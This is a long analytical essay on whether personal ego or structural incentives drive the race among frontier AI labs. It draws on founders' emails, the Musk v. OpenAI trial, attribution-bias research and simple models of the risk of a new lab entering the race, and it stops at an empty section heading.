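# Whether ego or incentives drive the race to build AI first

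## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Several companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary by company. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their leaders have repeatedly said that the technology could be catastrophic, yet they keep trying to build it first. Some observers attribute this to ego and others, including many people inside the labs, to incentives.

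In May 2023 more than 350 executives and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged world leaders in September 2026 to cooperate on governing AI because it could outrun human control. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, asked what such a warning means from people who are still competing to make the technology more powerful.

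Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Altman and Amodei still run their companies. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, while Musk runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

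That chronology fits either account. A founder of OpenAI started one of the two later labs and a group of former OpenAI staff started the other, which looks like a quarrel within a small circle. But a field with this much money and promise would probably have drawn newcomers anyway.

### What counts as ego and what counts as incentive

A personal explanation attributes the race to the traits, motives and beliefs of the people leading it, while a structural explanation attributes it to rewards and pressures that would act on anyone in their position. In the popular version of the dispute, "ego" and "incentives" each cover several possible causes, which would leave different evidence.

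Ego here means a desire for status, personal rivalry, a wish for control, or overconfidence. A leader who wants status wants the credit for being first, and would be unhappy to see another lab build AGI safely even at no financial loss. A leader driven by personal rivalry wants to beat one particular person, and might happily lose to someone else. A leader who wants control wants to decide how the technology is used, so this motive should show up in fights over boards, shares and voting rights. Overconfidence doesn't require a selfish motive, since even a modest, public-spirited founder can overrate their own judgment or their lab's ability to handle a dangerous system.

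The personal explanation includes sincere conviction as well as ego. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives his reasons for building AI: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks that abstaining would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Even if readers doubt his reasoning, someone who believes it has a motive to race besides wanting status or responding to investors.

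There are three main structural forces. The first-mover reward is the extra profit, power or credit that goes to whoever arrives first. Investor pressure comes from people who have paid for the computing and expect a return. Fear of a rival can drive a lab even without the other two, since a lab that wants nothing from winning may still dread what happens if a less careful competitor wins. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back.

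Credit for building AI first can be classed as either ego or an incentive, which causes a good deal of confusion. Ethics Unwrapped attributes the race to incentives, among which it includes the prestige of winning and a place in the history books. It also describes an employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it, and who explained staying on by mentioning a nice house and car. Pay of that kind would tempt nearly anyone, so it belongs with the structural forces. A place in history tempts some people far more than others, and when it motivates someone because they want it unusually badly, the explanation is personal, even though the prize is external.

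Fear of a rival needs to be separated from personal rivalry in the same way, by asking whether a lab's leaders would relax if their competitor had a new chief executive. If so, their motive is personal, but if the competitor's chips and models would frighten them just as much under anyone's management, the pressure is structural.

### Why there is a race, who enters it, and how fast it goes

People who argue over whether ego or incentives drive the AI race are often answering different questions. Some are explaining why there is a race, others why these particular people are in it, and others why it moves so fast.

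A small model helps to show how the answers can come apart. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, used it to describe visitors deciding whether to drop money in a museum's donation jar. Let $a$ be the probability that a person acts, $s$ the push from the situation and $d$ the push from the person's own disposition. Then

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s + d$$

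Positive numbers make acting more likely and negative numbers make it less likely. With no pressure from the situation ($s=0$), someone with a disposition of $d=1$ acts 73 percent of the time and someone with $d=-1$ acts 27 percent of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the act is founding an AGI lab and that ten people have the means to do it. All ten are reluctant, with $d=-1$, and nothing in their situation pushes them to do it. Each will probably stay out. But a race needs only two entrants, and if the ten decide independently, the chance that at least two go ahead is about 80 percent. Removing any one of them lowers that chance only to about 74 percent. So the existence of a race may depend very little on any individual, and a large enough pool of capable people can produce one even without strong incentives.

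The question of who enters can have a different answer. If half of the pool is eager ($d=1$) and half is reluctant ($d=-1$), on average nearly three-quarters of the entrants will be eager. An observer who looked only at the founders would find them unusually ambitious and might conclude that ambition had caused the race, when it had only influenced who entered.

Musk's account of why he entered the race shows how the two questions differ. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him as saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. His claim that AI was happening anyway is about why there is a race. It removes one reason for staying out, that doing so would prevent something, but gives no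 reason for going in. His reason for going in is a personal preference for participating, which many people who share his forecast don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this attitude is the main factor at most labs.

Speed is a matter of degree, so ego and incentives can more easily both shape it. A leader already in the race decides how long to test a model before release and how much computing power to give safety research, but those decisions also depend on how close the nearest competitor is and when the money will run out. Contest models, which describe mathematically how rivals spend effort to win a prize, deal mostly with this part of the problem. Under Amodei's 2026 proposal for a slower pace, Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own, but limits on the rate of progress would need other companies to agree. If he is right, a leader's character can affect a lab's precautions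 considerably, but its pace less so.

The three answers can differ. Investors may set the pace at a lab whose founder started it out of vanity, and two founders who entered for high-minded reasons may speed up because neither can bear to lose to the other. The causes also affect each other. One founder's ego becomes part of the next founder's incentives, because a lab founded out of a grudge is one more competitor for every other lab.

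### Two tests

Two comparisons could in principle separate the effect of ego from that of incentives. One is to see whether a lab slows down when a different chief executive takes over but the investors and rivals stay the same. The other is to see whether the same leader behaves differently when given different funding, competitors or legal duties.

In the model, the eager founder races 99 percent of the time under heavy pressure ($s=4$) and the reluctant one 95 percent, so replacing one with the other changes almost nothing. Without the pressure, the eager founder races 73 percent of the time and the reluctant one 27 percent. Removing the pressure therefore affects the reluctant founder most, with a drop from 95 percent to 27. The structural explanation predicts that new leaders will behave much like old ones and that old leaders will behave differently under new rules, while the personal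 explanation predicts the reverse.

Real cases are harder to interpret. Boards choose successors, and a board that wants speed will appoint someone who wants it too. If the lab then carries on as before, the cause may be the selection of the new leader rather than any pressure on them. Leaders also help to make their own positions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary with Altman still in charge, but he had a hand in that change, so this isn't a clean case of one person in two positions. The formula also works only if a given situation pushes everyone equally hard, and fame as a prize will pull hardest on people who crave it. In that case both tests can come out positive, and the cause is the combination of person and situation.

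Experiments avoid some of these problems because an experimenter can assign people to positions at random. Their drawback is that they use small stakes and people who don't run AI companies.

### Why outsiders blame character and insiders blame circumstances

Without such tests, people rely on judgment, and there are reasons to distrust it whether it favours ego or incentives. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a tendency to infer lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can explain entirely. In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of underestimating the power of situations.

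The classic demonstration comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In one of its experiments, described in Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, 51 Duke University students read a short essay that supported or opposed Fidel Castro. The researchers told some students that the writer had chosen the position and others that an instructor had assigned it. Every student then estimated what the writer really thought. Jones and Harris expected readers to infer nothing about the writer's attitude from an assigned essay. Readers still inferred a matching attitude, though a much weaker one than when told the writer had chosen the position.

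The finding held up when Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated a later version of the experiment with 7,197 participants and essays about the death penalty. On a scale from 1 (against capital punishment) to 15 (in favour), participants estimated the views of writers assigned a pro essay at 10.98 on average and those of writers assigned an anti essay at 4.45. This gap of 1.82 standard deviations is very large, and several other well-known effects in the same project shrank to about nothing. The earlier study had found a larger gap among American students (2.47) and a much smaller one among Japanese students (0.74).

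It's unclear how much of this is a mistake. Walker and colleagues point out that assignments don't fully determine what people write. In a 1980 study, only about 67 percent of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If a third of people refuse, a rational reader should treat compliance as slight evidence of sympathy. Walker and colleagues calculate that this evidence becomes negligible only when more than about 98 percent would comply. They also cite a 1982 experiment in which people who already knew a writer's views gave too much weight to the situation, so the bias isn't always towards explaining behaviour by character.

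In the AI race, a leader's conduct therefore stops being evidence about the leader only if almost anyone would do the same. Nobody knows what share of people would race in Altman's position. Outsiders are also badly placed to guess, because they see a chief executive's public appearances but not the financing agreement or what a competitor's unreleased model can do. Gilbert and Malone list this lack of awareness of the situation as one of four causes of the bias.

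Insiders see these things, so their testimony deserves weight. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, and they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, Axios reported. But explaining the race by competitive pressure is also convenient for insiders, because they carry less of the blame if anyone in their job would race. It also favours a common rule that binds competitors over restraint by their own lab alone. Research on how people explain themselves gives another reason for caution. It finds no general habit of blaming circumstances for one's own conduct, but people do tend to blame circumstances when events are bad and credit themselves when events are good, so a leader may well credit vision for the company's success and blame competition for its risks.

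Insiders help maintain some of the pressure they describe. A company that lobbies against a common rule, for example, is partly responsible for the absence of that rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a complaint of this kind from the politician Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require.

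## Status, rivalry and control in the founders' own records

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public several years of emails, texts and private notes by its founders. These are the best documentary evidence for the view that personal motives drive the race, since most of them date from long before the suit. They show rivalry and a struggle for control in detail, but they are weaker evidence that calmer people would have stayed out of the race.

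### How a rival to Google began

Musk's fear of AI seems to have come from Hassabis. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in about 2012, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind to keep watch on it, according to Time magazine's *The control key* (2023). Early in 2014 he tried to buy the whole company, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could promise enough computing power. That account comes from a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Mallaby thinks Musk was still bitter a year later and didn't want anyone to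 build AI if he couldn't.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and the researchers earning start-up pay. Musk replied within two hours that this was probably worth a conversation. Both messages appear in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of court exhibits and of emails that OpenAI published. A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, under which five people would govern the lab: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered,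 "Agree on all".

Anyone who believed that AGI was coming and that Google would otherwise own it could have written the May email, even without an unusual ego. The June email looks more like a wish for control, since Altman gave himself one of five votes on how the world would use AGI. Someone without that wish could have accepted the same forecast and left the votes to other people, or worked on regulation instead. Altman did promise to support regulation, but he suggested holding back a letter about it until the lab was under way.

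The best-known story about OpenAI's origin begins with a personal quarrel. Metz and colleagues describe Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, where he argued late into the evening with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won. Musk thought the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later said this was the last straw. The two soon stopped speaking. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI grew out of that dinner.

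The dates don't fit this story well. Musk had agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June, before the party, so the insult can't have given him the idea, though it may have hardened his commitment. But a reader of *OpenAI email archives* points out that Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to 2013, in which case the grudge could have come first. Even then, Musk and Page disagreed about whether it matters if machines replace people, and someone with no grudge against Page might not want a person with his views in charge of AGI. Personal rivalry should also fade when the rival leaves, but by 2017 Sundar Pichai was running Google and its founders had stepped back, and Musk was as alarmed about the company as ever.

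DeepMind's ethics board first met on 14 August 2015 at Musk's company SpaceX. DeepMind's founders had made independent oversight a condition of selling to Google. Hassabis hoped to keep the best researchers together in a single careful project. According to Mallaby, Hassabis came to feel that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and used them to double-cross him. The emails show that Musk had agreed to a plan for a rival lab seven weeks before the meeting, which supports part of Hassabis's complaint.

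Musk's conduct here fits a wish for control better than a wish for credit. Google owned DeepMind, so he could only advise it. Someone content with advising could have stayed and pressed for safety from inside, though an adviser with no power over Google had fair reason to doubt that advice would be enough. Hassabis's plan would also have put one project, presumably his, in charge of AGI. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called Hassabis the most competitive person he had ever met.

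In November 2015 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, hoped the lab would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company. But about three weeks later, on the day of the December launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and proposed raising pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

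Some of this would have happened without Musk's temperament, because large companies were competing for the people who could build advanced AI well before anyone founded a lab to stop Google. In 2012 the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton and two of his students $12 million to join it. Hinton responded by holding an auction. Baidu, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google bid, and Google won at $44 million. By the end of that year, Facebook and Google were both trying to buy DeepMind.

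### Who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company to raise the money. The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares, and on 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence, and he accepted that if everyone else on it was against them, "we should probably lose".

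A week later Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who had left Google to help found OpenAI, sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and argued against responding with a company in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the two men made a firm commitment to stay.

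This exchange is better evidence of ego than anything from 2015, because it lets us compare the founders. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear of DeepMind and his wish to build AGI, yet they offered to give up their equity and their own control to keep working with him, so fear of a rival didn't make everyone who felt it demand the top position. Musk's reported wish for a title he disliked, so that others would know who was in charge, is also a fairly clear sign of a desire for status, although the account comes from Sutskever and Brockman. He may also have expected control because he had provided about 70 percent of the cash by his own reckoning, and people who pay for most of something usually expect a large say in it.

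The email was just as blunt with Altman. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. The next day Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported that Altman also said he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had found their messages childish at times and needed ten days away to think. The email shows that two close colleagues suspected Altman of wanting something other than AGI, but it doesn't establish what he wanted.

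All four men wanted to build AGI but disagreed about who should be in charge. Their quarrel therefore explains who came to lead which lab much better than it explains why there was a race.

Brockman's private notes are less high-minded than the email he sent with Sutskever. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, he wrote in an entry from about the same time that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk had just told the others that nobody would give a nonprofit the billions they needed. Brockman wrote that if they raised the money, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him", even at something Musk was great at.

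That last remark expresses personal rivalry in the narrow sense, because it was about beating Musk, not Google. The billion dollars counts as a structural motive, as does the ordinary wish for money. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control.

### Musk leaves and starts again

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, advised him that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the most promising option, because car sales could pay for the research. Musk agreed, but Altman and the others refused, and Musk resigned from the board in February. Rivlin (2025) writes in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* that Altman did not want to work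 for such a mercurial boss, and that the race "had always been personal for Musk".

Karpathy's argument, however, was about cost. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and he thought OpenAI's funding could never grow enough to compete. A modest chief executive with the same figures might also have proposed a merger, though perhaps not with a company he ran. Musk was also worried about appearances. He told the others he wouldn't let people go on thinking he had more say at OpenAI, or gave it more time, than he did.

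In December 2018 Elon Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero unless its resources and execution changed dramatically. He compared it to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he thought was hopelessly behind SpaceX, and said Bezos's ego kept him from seeing this. The founders apparently used ego to explain their competitors' behavior, as other people do.

Overconfidence is clearest in the technical forecasts. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. Six months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed it was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, in a similar time. Neither happened. Someone who expected safety to take decades would have had reason to slow down, so overconfidence could have mattered even if nobody at OpenAI cared about glory. But Musk stayed in the race despite his pessimism. According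 to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said he would work on AGI at Tesla instead because he thought OpenAI would fail.

The break was fairly friendly until October 2022, when Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion when he had provided most of its early money. He called it "a bait and switch". Altman answered that OpenAI had offered Musk equity, which Musk hadn't wanted. In February 2023 Altman told Musk that Musk was his hero and that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He started xAI the following month, according to OpenAI's timeline (2024).

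Musk had turned down the shares, so money is a poor explanation of his grievance, which sounds more like one about credit and control. Over eight years the person he didn't trust with AGI had changed from Page to Hassabis to Altman, so a feud with any one of them can't explain all of his distrust. This doesn't show that the grievance produced xAI. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and shown how much there might be to gain from AI, which was probably reason enough for a newcomer with Musk's money to enter the field.

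### What the trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. He asked the court to remove them from their posts and award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Musk's lawyers portrayed the two as having enriched themselves from a charity, while OpenAI portrayed Musk as a resentful founder trying to damage a competitor.

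Musk's side got its best moments from Brockman's journal. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI, for which he paid nothing, was worth close to $30 billion. He said the entry about $1 billion described a result that would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he hadn't. Molo also asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

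Musk also struggled under cross-examination. After he testified that Tesla was not pursuing AGI, a defence lawyer produced his March 2026 post predicting that Tesla would be one of the companies to make it. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) also describes a 2016 email in which Musk told a colleague he was worried that DeepMind was moving very fast. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because the "sense of urgency is not as high". The email is unusually direct evidence about pace. Musk feared AI as much as anyone in the case, but he wanted an organisation that would hurry when he thought a competitor was ahead.

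Musk's own expert witness attributed the race to incentives, although the lawsuit was about the bad faith of particular people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified that the economic value of AGI creates enormous incentives to be first, that safety may become secondary as a result, and that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

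*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. She had told the court that the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jury didn't decide why anyone had acted as they did, so its verdict doesn't clear Altman and Brockman of wanting money or power, or show that Musk sued out of spite.

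### Where the journalists differ

Journalists weigh the motives differently. Metz and colleagues give a role to ego, fear and money, and quote Altman's summary of the founders' relations: "There is disagreement, mistrust, egos." Rivlin treats the race as personal for Musk but explains OpenAI's later choices mostly by the cost of researchers and computing. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes how dependence on Microsoft and Google pulled Altman and Hassabis away from their early ideals. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) compares the AI companies to colonial empires and presents the pursuit of ever-larger models as a choice by OpenAI's leaders, who could have pursued other kinds of AI.

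A reviewer on LessWrong says Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The reviewer disagrees, and thinks much of Mallaby's own evidence suggests that Altman and Musk set off the race. The reviewer also thinks the often-cited competition with China was more of an excuse.

Their disagreement depends on whether Hassabis's single project could have lasted if nobody had founded OpenAI. The bidding of 2012 suggests that it couldn't, because several rich companies already wanted the same researchers. But AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, when, by the reviewer's account, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that the incentives for gradualism then "crumbled". The founders' quarrels probably brought the race forward by some years, but some kind of race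 would probably have happened without them.

### Whose records survive

The documents come mostly from people trying to win a lawsuit. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The fuller notes that OpenAI published show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that was "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI was also selective, omitting parts of Brockman's journal. The jury never heard about a text that Musk allegedly sent Brockman two days before the trial, warning that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge ruled that OpenAI's lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

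Testimony about events a decade old has a similar problem. Musk and Brockman both claimed a leading part in persuading Sutskever to leave Google, and each had reason to remember it that way. The emails from 2015 and 2017 are more reliable on such points, though their writers were often bargaining with one another and would have chosen their words with that in mind.

The records also have a gap that no court could have filled, because only people who entered the race left a record of racing. They show the ambition of Musk and Altman, but not how many equally ambitious people did something else. Altman's June 2015 list of five governors gives a few examples. It included Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, who all had the money to start a lab, and none of them runs one. Brockman's 2017 notes record Musk's complaint that Moskovitz had donated but never turned up, and that Gates hadn't even stopped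 by the office.

Of those three, Gates at least may have stayed out of the race because he doubted the technology would work, which would give even a very competitive person little reason to join, rather than because he had a smaller ego. Metz and colleagues report that he told Altman and Brockman over dinner that he doubted large language models could work, and that he would stay sceptical until one could do something like pass an advanced biology exam. They came back five months later, in August 2022, with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right.

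## The belief that one's own lab must win

Some leaders of AI companies seem to believe that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that they can't trust their rivals with it. This belief is hard to class as either ego or an incentive because it combines sincere conviction with fear of a rival. It depends on a leader's opinion of themselves and of particular people, but it becomes more pressing as a rival gets closer to AGI. An early example is Altman's wish in 2015 for "someone other than Google" to develop AI first.

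### When selfish and altruistic motives agree

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would do best if his own company won, and that this belief is the main explanation for the race. He had been reading an advance copy of *The AGI Chronicles*, the journalist Kevin Roose's book about the race, and took its main theme to be the rivalry between the three men. None of them trusts the other two with very powerful AI. They all have plenty of money already, so Cowen finds it too cynical to explain their conduct by money alone. When they plead altruism, he writes, "you should actually believe them", even though they also have selfish reasons to want to win.

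The selfish motive in Cowen's model is a wish for power, by which he means the ability to achieve things before anyone else can. This needn't involve coercion. Someone who expects to use that ability well will see little difference between his own interest and the world's. Cowen accepts that the leaders worry about safety, but thinks they worry more about losing.

When both motives lead to the same action, we can't tell from the action which one produced it. In June 2026 Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, discussed a decision about Anthropic's Fable model that cut off would-be competitors. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson saw a hard-nosed business decision, while Anthropic's staff and supporters saw a regrettable safety decision that would keep AGI in responsible hands, meaning their own. Gruber (2026) quotes his blunter conclusion that Anthropic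 doesn't think anyone else should be making frontier language models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) takes the cynical view that Cowen rejects, treating Amodei's warnings as a convenient way to crush his competition.

Cowen suggests watching what the companies spend on computing, since that commits real money. Spending was still increasing in September 2026, despite talk of a pause. This is good evidence against the idea that the leaders would rather slow down alone than risk losing. It is weaker evidence for Cowen's model, because a leader who wanted only profit would spend the same way.

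Amodei, Altman and Musk could all be right to distrust one another, but however sincere they are, at most one of them can be right that the world would be best off if his own company won. Cowen would rather see all three companies finish roughly level with Meta and Google.

### The race to the top

Amodei has given the most detailed defence of joining the race for the world's sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks a careful company can reduce the risk. His stated aim for Anthropic was to reduce the risk from the whole industry "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

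Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and its analyses of risk so that the public can oversee the industry better. It also tries to make caution an advantage in hiring. Amodei says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works without anyone directing it.

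The hiring story is plausible, since AI companies have been bidding against one another for researchers for more than a decade. But the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may misjudge what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 post on Philipp Dubach's site, suggests that rival labs' safety policies may resemble Anthropic's because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see, and a published safety policy is much easier to see than a decision to train the next model more slowly.

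Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### When joining the race reduces the risk

The argument for a new lab to join the race works only if several things are true. AGI must be coming whether or not the lab joins. Careful builders must be able to make it safer, because if it is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, it doesn't matter who wins. The lab must be more careful than its rivals and stay that way under pressure. It must also have a fair chance of winning or of improving what the others do. Finally, its arrival must not make the others hurry so much that the harm outweighs the gain.

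A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that without the new lab the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If the new lab joins, it wins one time in three, and the risk is then only 10 percent because it is careful. Its rivals win the other two times in three, but they are now hurrying, so their risk rises to 22 percent. The total is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 22\% = 18\%$$

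Joining has reduced the risk by two points. If the rivals' risk had risen to 25 percent instead, the total would have been 20 percent, the same as if the new lab had never joined. Above 25 percent, joining increases the total risk, even though the new lab is twice as safe as its rivals were before it arrived.

In general, let $w$ be the new lab's chance of winning, $c$ its own risk if it wins, $r_0$ the risk without it, and $r$ the rivals' risk once it has joined. Joining helps if

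$$r - r_0 < \frac{w}{1-w}\,(r_0 - c)$$

The left side is the harm done by hurrying the others. The right side is the most harm the new lab's carefulness can make up for, which is five points in the example. If the lab has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, that limit falls to about one point, and the example's two-point rise exceeds it. The same happens if the founder has overrated the lab's carefulness and the lab's actual risk is 18 percent.

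The race to the top would work by reducing $r$. If a lab's example lowers its rivals' risk by three percentage points while the added competition raises it by two, their risk falls to 19 percent, and joining helps even if the new lab never wins. So Amodei's case can hold even if Anthropic doesn't come first, as long as its good example reduces risk more than the extra hurry increases it. Otherwise, Anthropic's chance of winning must be high enough to make up the difference.

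The calculation also shows how a series of well-meaning founders can raise the risk. Suppose two labs are already racing, and three more join one after another. Each new founder expects their lab to carry a 10 percent risk and have the same chance of winning as every other lab. Each correctly predicts that joining will add two percentage points to the rivals' risk. But the founders are wrong about being more careful, and their labs turn out to be as dangerous as the rest.

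| New lab | Risk before it joins | Risk its founder expects | Actual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Second | 22% | 20.5% | 24% |
| Third | 24% | 22.8% | 26% |

All three founders think they are reducing the risk, and together they raise it from 20 to 26 percent.

### How much a new lab speeds up the others

It is hard to say how much a new lab speeds up its rivals, because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. Models give some idea of what might happen. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models identical labs that each choose how much of their computing to devote to capability research, which makes AI more powerful. With two labs, each devotes 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, each devotes 50 percent and the chance is 75 percent. With four or five, each devotes 95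 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set up the model so that three labs would produce it, so these figures aren't forecasts. The result also depends on how danger adds up across labs. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may spend a smaller share on capability research as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

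Gan's figures can be put into the entry calculation by assuming that the totals describe the risk from whichever lab wins and that every lab has an equal chance of winning. A careful third lab would then reduce the risk only if it kept its own risk below 9 percent while its rivals' stood at 75 percent. A fourth lab would only have to stay below 57 percent, because the others were already going nearly as fast as they could. Joining late is therefore easier to justify than joining early, at least for a lab that really is more careful, so the early founders had the most to justify.

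The entry calculation also favors new labs because it counts only the danger from the lab that wins. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, so another lab may cause one before a careful lab can finish.

### Why the most confident founder decides

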